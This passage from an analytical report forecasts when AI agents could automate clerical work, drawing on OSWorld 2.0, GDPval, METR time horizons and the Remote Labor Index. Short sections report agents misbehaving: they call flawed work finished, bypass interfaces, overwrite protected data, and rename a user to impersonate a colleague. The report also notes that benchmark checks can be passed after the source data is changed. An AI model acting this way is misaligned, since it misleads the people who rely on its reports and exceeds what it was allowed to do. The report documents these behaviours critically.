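A slope of 0.53 would have matched the result exactly. The 13-minute horizon in the middle row is also consistent with METR's comparison. Cotra gives a software horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model. That is about 55 times longer than 13 minutes, which is within METR's range of 40 to 100. The confidence interval on the 12 hours is wide, however, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 25 to 300.

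But one match is weak evidence for the method, and this one may be partly luck. The calculation assumes that every task in a benchmark has that benchmark's median length. If instead half the tasks in each benchmark take a quarter of the median time and half take four times the median, the same method with *β* at 0.6 predicts 28% instead of 15%. The real spread of lengths is different, but the example shows that ignoring it can cause an error larger than the prediction's six-point miss.

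The two benchmarks differ in more than task length. In OSWorld 2.0, new messages arrive while the agent is working, and it has to ask for some of the information it needs. Such tasks might be hard even if they took ten minutes. Some of the benchmark's tasks are easy for people but hard for agents, and *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that progress "transfers only partially from horizon-based scaling laws".

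The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers five operating systems, reports that people needed 46 steps and 207 seconds per task on Android but 89 steps and only 165 seconds on macOS. They spent some of that time waiting for apps to start or pages to respond, which makes a task longer without making it harder for an agent.

### Is the slope the same for office work?

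Nguyen and Fithian found that even on METR's software tasks, a single slope fits poorly in the range where this test begins. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

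If office tasks had the same flat stretch, only the 1.7 doublings between 30 and 96 minutes would reduce the odds of success. Even if *β* were 1 for those doublings, the formula would predict 49% success on the long tasks, more than twice the measured rate. Either computer use has no such flat stretch, or the workflows in OSWorld 2.0 are hard for reasons other than their length.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against carrying *β* over from software to offices. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept to those that a language model could at least partly do in text. They gave examples of each task to several of 41 models. People with experience of the job then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

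Success hardly depended on task length. A tenfold increase in length lowered the logit of success by only 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, compared with METR's 0.6. The slope varied among job families, and in about half of them Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. With a slope of 0.08, a success rate of 83.5% on two-minute tasks would fall to 76% on tasks 48 times longer, and the time horizon would be more than 30,000 hours, which has no practical meaning. METR treats a slope below 0.25 as too weak for a time horizon to be useful, so by that rule a time horizon isn't useful for these tasks.

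The two kinds of test measure different work, which could explain the contradiction. A model drafting a report produces one document, which a reader can accept despite small flaws. An agent filing an expense claim has to get each step right, because a wrong amount in the third form makes the later steps wrong too. Longer computer tasks have more such steps, so success rates should fall faster with length than they do for drafting. Clerks do both kinds of work. The flat slope is probably the better guide for drafting letters and summaries, while a slope near 0.6 is more plausible for work that runs through several systems.

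The slope also affects how suddenly automation would arrive. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, but their curve is so flat that each doubling raises the share of acceptable answers only a little. That share rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. On 1.5-hour tasks, it went from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. A forecaster who combined their doubling time with METR's slope would predict an abrupt change that their data do not show.

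### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have also tried to predict benchmark scores directly. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI later analyzed the results. Most participants had worked in AI for five years or less, or not at all. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect rapid progress.

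| Question | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0%, soon revised to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, soon revised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
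| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On OSWorld, the median forecast was nearly 13 points too low, but it was still closer than the forecasts made by extending either the straight line or the odds. The optimists tended to see the benchmark as an engineering problem that more effort would solve. The pessimists doubted that language models could learn to work from images. Epoch AI considers that doubt overstated, since agents can complete much of OSWorld by writing scripts, though few people seem to have known this at the time.

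The forecasters predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high. Some had argued that scores follow an S-curve and rise quickly to the top once they reach the steep part. The curve flattened earlier than they expected, even though Epoch AI estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty. Forecasters can't work out where a score will level off just from knowing that it follows an S-curve.

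*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made a more demanding forecast. It predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator. In mid-July, the best score was 45.2%, according to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025). One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August.

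*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 62% on September 29 and Simular's agent 70% on October 3, so the predicted score was reached about a month late. A reader fairly objected that these scores came from OSWorld-Verified, whereas the prediction concerned the original OSWorld test. It is hard to say which version was easier, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about eight points higher on OSWorld-Verified than on the original, while Operator scored about seven points lower.

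In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in its scenario. The SWE-bench Verified score was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%. Software time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the speed predicted by a trajectory from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the speed on its published graph, which contained an error.

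Cotra, by contrast, underestimated progress. In January 2026, she extended METR's trend and predicted a time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. In early March, when Claude Opus 4.6 already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, she called her forecasts much too conservative.

On most of these benchmarks, forecasters missed by months, even when progress was fast. They were much less accurate about events outside the tests. The survey's median revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure, and only 58% of the participants who gave an 80% confidence interval for revenue included the true value. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error. But many of them assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, and even threefold growth from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

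The same people overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. Some had expected AI's effects on jobs to alarm voters within the year. Because the forecasters had underestimated revenue, no single correction for optimism or pessimism would have fixed both forecasts. Revenue is also only a loose guide to office automation, since it includes payments from programmers, students and companies that may not yet have changed any clerk's work.

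## Which office tasks the benchmarks contain and which they leave out

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score covers only the tasks in that benchmark. Before applying it to a job, a forecaster has to compare the benchmark's mix of tasks with the job's.

### From a benchmark average to a job average

An agent's expected success in a job is the sum of each task type's share of the job times the agent's success rate on that type:

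*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of the job's tasks that are of type *i*, *p*ᵢ is the agent's success rate on that type, and the shares add up to 1. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) recommends correcting benchmark scores this way, estimating the shares from records of what people use the system for.

Take an invented clerk who keeps customer records at an insurance company. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

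| Task type | Share of benchmark | Share of job | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data and updating records | 40% | 25% | 95% |
| Looking up information | 35% | 15% | 90% |
| Editing documents and spreadsheets | 20% | 10% | 85% |
| Settling unclear requests with other people | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| **Average success** | **88.5%** | **66%** | |

The agent scores the same on each type of task in both settings, but its average is more than 22 points lower in the job because the mix of tasks differs. The mix can also raise the average. For a data entry keyer who spends 90% of their time on tasks in the first row and 10% on tasks in the second, the same agent would average 94.5%.

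How much this changes the forecast date depends on how fast agents improve at the hard tasks. If the odds of success on every task type rise by a factor of 1.82 every four months, the rate estimated earlier from OSWorld's scores with METR's slope, the job average reaches 88.5% after about 11 months. If the odds for the task type in the last row grow only half as fast, it takes about 22 months.

If a benchmark contains no tasks of some type, the formula has no success rate for that type. If nobody had tested the tasks in the last row, a forecaster would know only that the job average was between 46% and 96%.

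The shares are also hard to find. The occupational database O\*NET rates the importance of each task, and *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) describes this rating as an average of survey answers on a five-point scale. A task rated 4 does not necessarily take twice as much time as one rated 2. Records of actual use are an alternative. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) has 852 tasks built from employees' sessions with AI agents at one company. But the sessions cover work that employees already give to agents, so they probably underrepresent the work employees keep for themselves.

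Gans argues that users encounter an AI system's weak spots more often than benchmark averages suggest. He compares the system to a bridge with one 2-meter span and a weaker 8-meter span. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the longer one, so the average weighted by time is 6.8 meters. A benchmark that tests every area equally is like the 5-meter average. The argument holds only if the areas where the system is weak also make up more of the work. That is plausible for unclear requests, but less so for data entry, which is common and easy for developers to train agents to do.

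The choice of tasks can also make a benchmark understate agents' ability. *OccuBench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, excludes tasks that were always solved and uses the hardest version of each remaining task. An agent would probably do better on an ordinary day's work than on such a test.

### What 43 benchmarks contain

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with US occupational data. They analyzed a sample of 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks. They built two lists from the O\*NET database. One divides work into 23 job families, such as office and administrative support, and then into occupations and tasks. The other contains 41 "skills", the researchers' term for activities that occur across occupations, such as "getting information". They gave the language model GPT-5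 the instruction for each sampled task and asked it to name every matching entry in either list.

The paper's main text and appendix give different accounts of how people checked the matches, and the paper does not explain the difference, though both put agreement at around 90%. In the main text, two annotators and the model agreed on 90.9% of job-family matches and 89.3% of skill matches in a sample of 90 tasks. In the appendix, three graduate students graded 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time.

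| Benchmark | Job families covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 39.1% (9 of 23) | 43.9% (18 of 41) |
| WorkArena | 26.1% (6 of 23) | 22.0% (9 of 41) |
| OSWorld | 30.4% (7 of 23) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| All 43 benchmarks | 56.5% (13 of 23) | 85.4% (35 of 41) |

The counts in brackets, which are calculated from the percentages, suggest that a single matching task is enough for a job family to count as covered. OSWorld's 30.4% is therefore not the share of a person's work that it tests.

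The benchmarks include clerical work if test examples are classified by job family alone. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article about the study, reports 3,186 test examples for office and administrative support, which employs 18.2 million people. That is about 175 examples per million workers, compared with about 1,660 for computer and mathematical occupations and 61 for management.

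The benchmarks' coverage of skills is much more lopsided. Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and that tasks involving other people are nearly absent. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, 6,840 tasks involve working with computers and none involve guiding and motivating subordinates. That omission matters little for clerks, who seldom have subordinates. It matters more that the benchmarks barely cover communicating with supervisors, and general office clerks also deal with callers and visitors. Wang and colleagues think the imbalance exists because researchers find it convenient to use tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check.

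In the study, getting information accounts for 3.1% of US employment and working with computers for 2.4%. These figures weight each occupation's workers by O\*NET's importance ratings, so the 2.4% is not the share of their time that people spend on computers. If 41 skills share 100%, the average is 2.4%, so neither skill is unusually rare at work. But the benchmarks test these two far more than the others.

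A benchmark task can also come from a clerk's field without resembling what the clerk does. Wang and colleagues found that 27.0% of the tasks require only one skill, while 32.6% require four or more. Many tasks leave out the context and intermediate steps that the same work would involve in an office.

### How complex a task agents can finish alone

Wang and colleagues also measured agents' autonomy, meaning how complex a task they can complete without help. A program divides the record of an agent's run into a hierarchy of steps, and a task's complexity is the number of steps at the finest level. Several clicks that serve one purpose count as a single step. The autonomy level is the highest complexity at which the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold:

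Autonomy = max{*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

SR(*k*) is the success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is the threshold. If an agent succeeds at 95% of tasks at level 1, 88% at level 2, 81% at level 3 and 70% at level 4 (invented figures), its autonomy level is 3 for an employer who requires 80% and 1 for an employer who requires 90%. In the study's examples, retrieving a contact's details from a phone system is a level 5 task, and filling in a PDF form with calculated tax credits is a level 12 task.

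Agents succeeded less often as tasks grew more complex, and the drop was steep even in software engineering. They did best at processing information and producing output, and worse at finding information and dealing with other people, even in simple tasks. Finding information is among the most heavily tested skills, so a lack of tests can't be the only reason agents are weaker at it. The runs came from many agents and date from before March 2026, so the success rates are too low for current agents, and the differences between skills may also have narrowed.

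Wang and colleagues prefer counting steps to measuring how long a task takes people, because that time also depends on who does the task. But they leave out how much the steps depend on one another and whether the situation changes along the way, neither of which they could estimate reliably from task descriptions. A complaint from a customer who keeps adding new facts could therefore get the same complexity rating as a routine form.

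### What a mapping by language model cannot show

A language model can identify the kind of work from a task's instruction, but not how much of the job the task represents. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports scores and how many of each occupation's relevant activities it tested. AI scored 0.85 for bookkeeping clerks, but the 11 test items covered two of the eight activities. It scored 0.83 for procurement clerks, where the test covered one of ten activities, and 0.85 for payroll clerks, based on three items.

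A task's instruction also doesn't show what the scoring program checks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, and found 13 in which an agent could change the source data and still pass. One task is to upload a file of user records. The researchers wrote three scripts for it, which uploaded five made-up users, only the first row, and scrambled email addresses. All three passed every test. The task is correctly labeled as record-keeping, but a pass does not show that the records are right.

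The labels are partly a matter of judgment. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match chatbot conversations to 332 O\*NET activities. They measured agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between the model and people. Raw agreement was well over 90%, because most activities plainly don't apply to a given conversation. The 90% agreement in Wang and colleagues' study is also raw agreement. Their graduate students judged labels that the model had already chosen, which probably makes agreement more likely than labeling from scratch.

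Tomlinson and colleagues also rated how much of each activity the AI could handle, from none to complete. A forecaster could use such ratings to avoid counting a whole activity when the AI can handle only a small part of it. Lee proposes benchmarks made of realistic sequences of work for each occupation. People who know the job would decide what quality is acceptable and what counts as a serious failure.

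### How the mix changes as agents arrive

A job's mix of tasks changes once employers start to automate it, while a benchmark's mix stays fixed. Employers have good reason to automate the easy tasks first. If the insurance company gives the agent the first three rows of the table, the clerk is left with the unclear requests, and the agent's expected success drops from 66% on the whole job to 40% on what remains. So the first tasks are automated earlier than the job average suggests, and the last ones later than the benchmark average suggests. The effect on the clerks depends on which tasks are automated. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites an argument by the economists Autor and Thompson that removing tasks that need little expertise raises wages but reduces employment, while removing expert tasks does the reverse.

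Firms can also redesign the work so that no agent has to click through a website. If a supplier sends its invoices as structured data, ordinary software can record them. An agent can also call a program's functions directly. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, tested how well the model Kimi-k2.5 made such calls in almost 5,000 scenarios from nine occupations. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended workflow, but made only about 60% of the required calls correctly. The test is a rough guide, because the same model also wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools.

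For at most 33% of the software that O\*NET lists, Somerstep and colleagues found connections that let an agent use the software without clicking. Where these connections exist, automation will come sooner, so a forecast from a benchmark based on clicking will be too late. For other software, the date of automation may depend on when somebody builds a connection.

The order of the steps in a job matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that gives AI several consecutive steps and has a worker check only the final result. Four suitable steps in a row then need one check, instead of the four they would need if human work separated them. A firm may automate a step that a person does better, because giving it to the person would interrupt the chain and require another check. The researchers compared this prediction with data on the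 tasks people use Claude for. AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighboring ones, and it did fewer steps in workflows where the steps suited to AI were scattered.

The reweighting formula misses this effect because it treats tasks as independent. The date moves earlier when tasks are clustered and later when they are scattered. In Demirer and colleagues' model, better AI may also change little until longer chains become worthwhile, and then change many steps at once. Who does the work could therefore change suddenly even if the job average rises smoothly.

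Automation also creates new tasks. In *OS-Omni*, one agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left one out. In an office, someone would have to find and correct such mistakes. *Beliefs about Bots*, which studies employers' plans for AI, predicts that quality assurance will shift toward limiting AI's errors. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) summarizes a more general point by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, that new tasks in which people have an advantage can raise demand for labor.

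The need for people to check agents' output and handle exceptions delays job losses, but not the date when agents can do the original tasks. The delay may be short. Demirer and colleagues expect that a firm might need only one worker, possibly a less skilled one, to check the output of many automated steps.

### Whether skills transfer to untested tasks

A benchmark's mix of tasks would matter less if agents had one general ability that improved all their work together, because a narrow test could then track progress on tasks it doesn't contain. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also predicts scores well from one number per model, though it cites an analysis that found a second pattern, in which some models are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

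Training experiments offer more direct evidence. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports on a model trained on general agent tasks that included no software engineering. After training, the model scored 5.8 points higher on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro and 9.6 points higher on Toolathlon, which covers 32 applications. These results come from a single training run and have no confidence intervals. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), training in a simulated customer-support workplace also improved results on Toolathlon, whose tasks include grading assignments and managing servers.

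Agents' scores can also fall when the software changes. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) gave 13 phone-using agents the same tasks in different apps of the same kind, and their average success fell from 46.0% to 32.7%. *OS-Omni* found that three leading models outperformed people on Linux, the system used in OSWorld, which few clerks work on. The best results in its macOS and iOS tests were 25.6 and 33.5 points below people's.

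Small models' scores drop the most from one desktop benchmark to another. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B had a reported score of 52.3% on OSWorld but completed only 5.7% of the tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026). GPT-5.4 completed 68.3%, about seven points below its score on OSWorld-Verified. A small model's high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a forecast, but the leading models' scores seem to carry over fairly well between similar desktop tasks.

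A shared factor still isn't enough to work out the success rates missing from the reweighting formula. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on telephone calls than on forms, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, but using the forms score for calls would overestimate success by 30 points. The correlation also comes only from existing tests, which hardly include dealing with other people, so it is weak evidence about that kind of work.

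Forecasters can convert a measured drop in score into a delay. At the rate of progress estimated for OSWorld, the drop from 46.0% to 32.7% in unfamiliar apps equals a delay of just under four months. Forecasters can't make the same calculation for a clerk's telephone calls until someone tests agents on them.

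## From short tasks to whole pieces of office work

The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. Clerks do such tasks as steps in longer work, like settling an expense claim or ordering equipment for a department. An agent that takes on the whole job has to find a figure in an email, check it against a bank record and enter it in a third system. A manager may send a new instruction halfway through. Some facts may be missing, and the agent then has to notice and ask someone.

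Another person will also use the result. If a claim contains nine correct amounts and one wrong one, the accountant who receives it has to find the error or send the whole claim back, so an agent that produces such claims may save the office very little time.

### How OSWorld 2.0 tests a workflow

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 tasks, in June 2026 to test work of this kind. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and 69.6% of the tasks take more than an hour. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of all the tasks, based on tutorials, online discussions and their own work experience. Interviews with practitioners also produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely.

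The lab built 31 private websites for the tasks, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and several business portals. It filled them with records that are consistent with one another, as a real person's would be. In some tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent can get a missing fact only by asking a simulated user, which is a language model that answers from a fixed set of facts.

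When the agent finishes, the scoring program compares the final state of the files and websites with a list of checks, about 27 per task on average. The order of the agent's actions doesn't affect the score. A language model judges what a program can't, such as whether an email suits the situation, and these judgments make up 11.5% of the total score.

Two people completed every OSWorld 2.0 task before the release. That shows the tasks are possible, but it isn't a human baseline, because the lab removed or rewrote tasks that proved unworkable. A forecaster therefore can't calculate the gap between agents and humans in percentage points. The human score could be well below 100%, since a careful clerk might also miss one check in 27.

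More than 40% of the tasks are in research, education and creative production rather than office work. New messages arrive in only ten tasks, and six require the agent to ask the user something. An agent that failed all 16 could still complete 85% of the benchmark, so most failures must have other causes.

### The expense claim

One task begins with a short request to submit a reimbursement claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to do the following:

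1. Read the company's guidelines, which are already open, for the account codes and the rules on attachments.
2. Find the receipts and e-tickets in the user's email, and match them with the travel charges in the user's bank account.
3. Look up the employee details that the form requires. The user hasn't mentioned them, but they appear in an earlier expense report.
4. Notice a new email that changes the claim, and revise what it has already entered.
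5. Ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence.
6. Attach the documents, review the form and submit it.

This task requires agents to read documents, search email and fill in forms, as the short benchmarks do. Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence and carried it through the portal, but by the time it submitted the claim, it had lost the exact daily allowances and some details of the attachments.

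### Why agents failed

The best agent in June, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. XLANG Lab examined the records of the runs and concluded that agents could operate the software but lost track of the overall task.

A purchase-order task shows two ways this can happen. The agent has to add approved purchases to a workbook while colleagues post changes to the budget and the permitted suppliers in a chat. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 used the program's visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed one colleague's approval. A supervisor might spot the damaged row quickly, but the missing purchase would probably go unnoticed until somebody asked where it was.

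Agents also guessed when they should have asked. In a visa application with missing financial evidence, the weaker agents submitted an incomplete form without asking the user for the documents. Some failures had more to do with speed. On one booking site, a pop-up kept moving, and its close button had shifted by the time the agent clicked. That problem may be rare in offices, but it can stop an agent completely.

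The agents rarely corrected their own work. Less than 7% of their activity was error recovery and repair, and they sometimes did nothing about a problem they had noticed. This also happens on short tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test in which agents edited documents, spreadsheets and slides in a browser. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agents reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation, so a clerk reading the report would have no warning that the file contained an error.

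Some agents got around obstacles in ways an employer might not allow. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface a user would see in about a third of their runs. One agent repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Checks on the final result don't always catch such behavior, so XLANG Lab reports safety separately from completion.

### Scores since June

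A partial score is the average fraction of checks passed, but it is easy to misread as the share of tasks an agent can do. Epoch AI keeps it in its data and charts full completion instead. The two figures together also show how far an agent gets on the tasks it doesn't finish. If *F* is the full completion rate and *P* is the partial score, its average score on unfinished tasks is

(*P* − *F*)/(1 − *F*)

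For Opus 4.8, this is (0.548 − 0.206)/(1 − 0.206), or 43%. So on a typical unfinished task, the agent failed more than half of the checks and was usually more than one step from finishing.

Developers have published higher scores since then, but often only partial ones. Steel.dev, which tracks agents' results, records which metric and version of the benchmark each developer used. Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, maintains a leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*. The table combines that leaderboard with Steel.dev's entries and with figures that Tabbit reproduces from Anthropic's September release.

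| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June version |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's own run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic's September comparison |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Top entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
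| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August version |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset of the August version |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not listed | 70.5% | OpenAI, offline subset of the August version |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Google, offline subset, best of three runs |

The best agents probably now complete between 30% and 45% of the tasks. A narrower estimate isn't possible, because results for Opus 5 alone differ by 13 points, more than the difference between most of the models in the table. Neither leaderboard has a score for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

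An agent with a higher partial score doesn't always finish more tasks. Simular's agent had a partial score six points higher than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, but completed fewer tasks. An employer who needs finished claims would choose Muse Spark, while one who has a clerk to complete the drafts would choose Simular's agent.

On unfinished tasks, Fable 5.1 averaged 62%, up from 43% for Opus 4.8, though the change in grading may account for some of the increase. The newer agents seem to finish more tasks and get further on the ones they don't finish.

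Results are similar on a similar benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries and includes more programming and less clicking than OSWorld 2.0. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks and had an average score of 77.4%, both almost the same as in Opus 5's best result. Snorkel AI also lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2.

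### WorkArena++ and TheAgentCompany

WorkArena++ combines ServiceNow operations into longer jobs, such as setting up a new employee or dividing work among colleagues. It has 682 tasks at two levels of difficulty. At the easier level, the agent receives the instructions in a chat, while at the harder level it receives a ticket, as an employee would, and has to look up the procedure in the company's help articles.

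GPT-4o failed nearly all the tasks it attempted in the original test. When the BrowserGym team tested newer models at the end of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 39.1% of the tasks with instructions in the chat, but less than 1% of those that began with a ticket. The work was similar, so most of the gap seems to come from having to find the procedure. These scores are two years old and can't show what current agents do, but they show how much a score can depend on what the agent receives at the start.

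TheAgentCompany, which Frank Xu and colleagues published in December 2024, simulates a small software company. Agents use the company's websites for code, files, project plans and chat, and language models play their coworkers. The 175 tasks cover software, project management, data science, human resources, finance and administration.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the first round, completed 24.0% of the tasks. It completed 30% of the software tasks, one of the 12 finance tasks and none of the 15 administrative ones. The researchers had expected some of the administrative work to be easier for people than programming. One agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the best full completion rate to 30.3%, and it scored 39.3% with partial credit included.

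That partial score isn't comparable with those from OSWorld 2.0, because TheAgentCompany gives half the credit for passing checks along the way and the other half only for finishing the whole task. An agent that passes 80% of the checks gets 40%, whereas OSWorld 2.0 would give it about 80%.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, tests finished documents instead of the use of software. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. The occupations include medical secretaries, customer service representatives, order clerks, and shipping and inventory clerks. The agent receives a written request, usually with reference files, and produces a document such as a spreadsheet, report or set of slides. Another professional from the same occupation then compares the agent's document with one made by a human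 colleague, without knowing which is which.

When the benchmark was introduced, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had won or tied 83.0% of comparisons. These percentages don't measure how many tasks a model fully completed, or give partial credit for unfinished ones.

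More recent results often come from GDPval-AA, a variant run by Artificial Analysis that ranks models against one another with Elo, the chess rating system. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, Opus 5 scored 1,861 and Fable 5 scored 1,747. Under the usual Elo formula, a 114-point lead means graders would prefer Opus 5's work to Fable 5's about 66% of the time. A forecaster can't convert these scores into a success rate against people.

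Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests finished work more strictly. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200 per project. Three reviewers compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

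The best agent passed 2.5% when the index was released. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) reports that the best score rose to 41.3% in November 2026 with Fable 5.2, from 17.9%, apparently for Fable 5.1. Anthropic produced both figures itself, but its grading was probably not much more lenient than that of the human reviewers, since the 17.9% is close to the 15.8% they gave the previous model, Fable 5.

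The index provides little evidence about clerical work. It includes architecture, animation, audio and 3D design, and it leaves out customer service and any other project that requires talking to the client. But some of the earliest successes were in report writing and data retrieval, which are closer to office work than most of the other projects.

### Why the scores disagree

GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of GDPval's comparisons, while GPT-5.5, a newer model, passed only 6.3% of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks compare an agent's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so a stricter pass standard can explain only part of the gap. The kind of work seems to matter more. A language model can write a memo or a spreadsheet directly, but to redesign a bathroom it has to operate drawing software and keep a floor plan, a 3D model and the rendered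 pictures consistent. GPT-5.5 produced a convincing picture of one bathroom with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude.

For most clerical documents, GDPval is therefore the better guide to quality, and the Remote Labor Index gives too pessimistic an estimate. But GDPval gives the agent much of the context that a clerk would have to collect. When OpenAI shortened the requests and left out some of that context, GPT-5 did worse. The WorkArena++ results are consistent with this. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) predicts that agents will become more useful in practice as scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise, but argues that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do whole digital jobs.

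A benchmark score can depend as much on the grader as on the model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human reviewers on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so a forecaster could use an AI judge to compare models, but not to decide when agents reach a required success rate. At the rate of progress estimated earlier from OSWorld, mistaking 6.3% for 17.9% would make the forecast almost eight months too early.

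OSWorld 2.0 avoids most of this problem because programs do most of the grading. But a task counts as complete only if it passes every check, so a wrong account code and a forgotten file name are treated alike. An accountant might accept a claim with one of those errors and reject a claim with the other. Full completion is probably too strict a measure of usable work, and the partial score is much too generous.

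### How well short tasks predicted long ones

The earlier calculation from two-minute tasks came within six points of Opus 4.8's result on OSWorld 2.0, but it relied on an assumed slope. Comparing several models avoids that assumption.

| Model | OSWorld, short tasks | OSWorld 2.0, full completion | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 8.3% |
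| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 36.1% in Anthropic's comparison | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 31.4% to 44.3% | Not listed |

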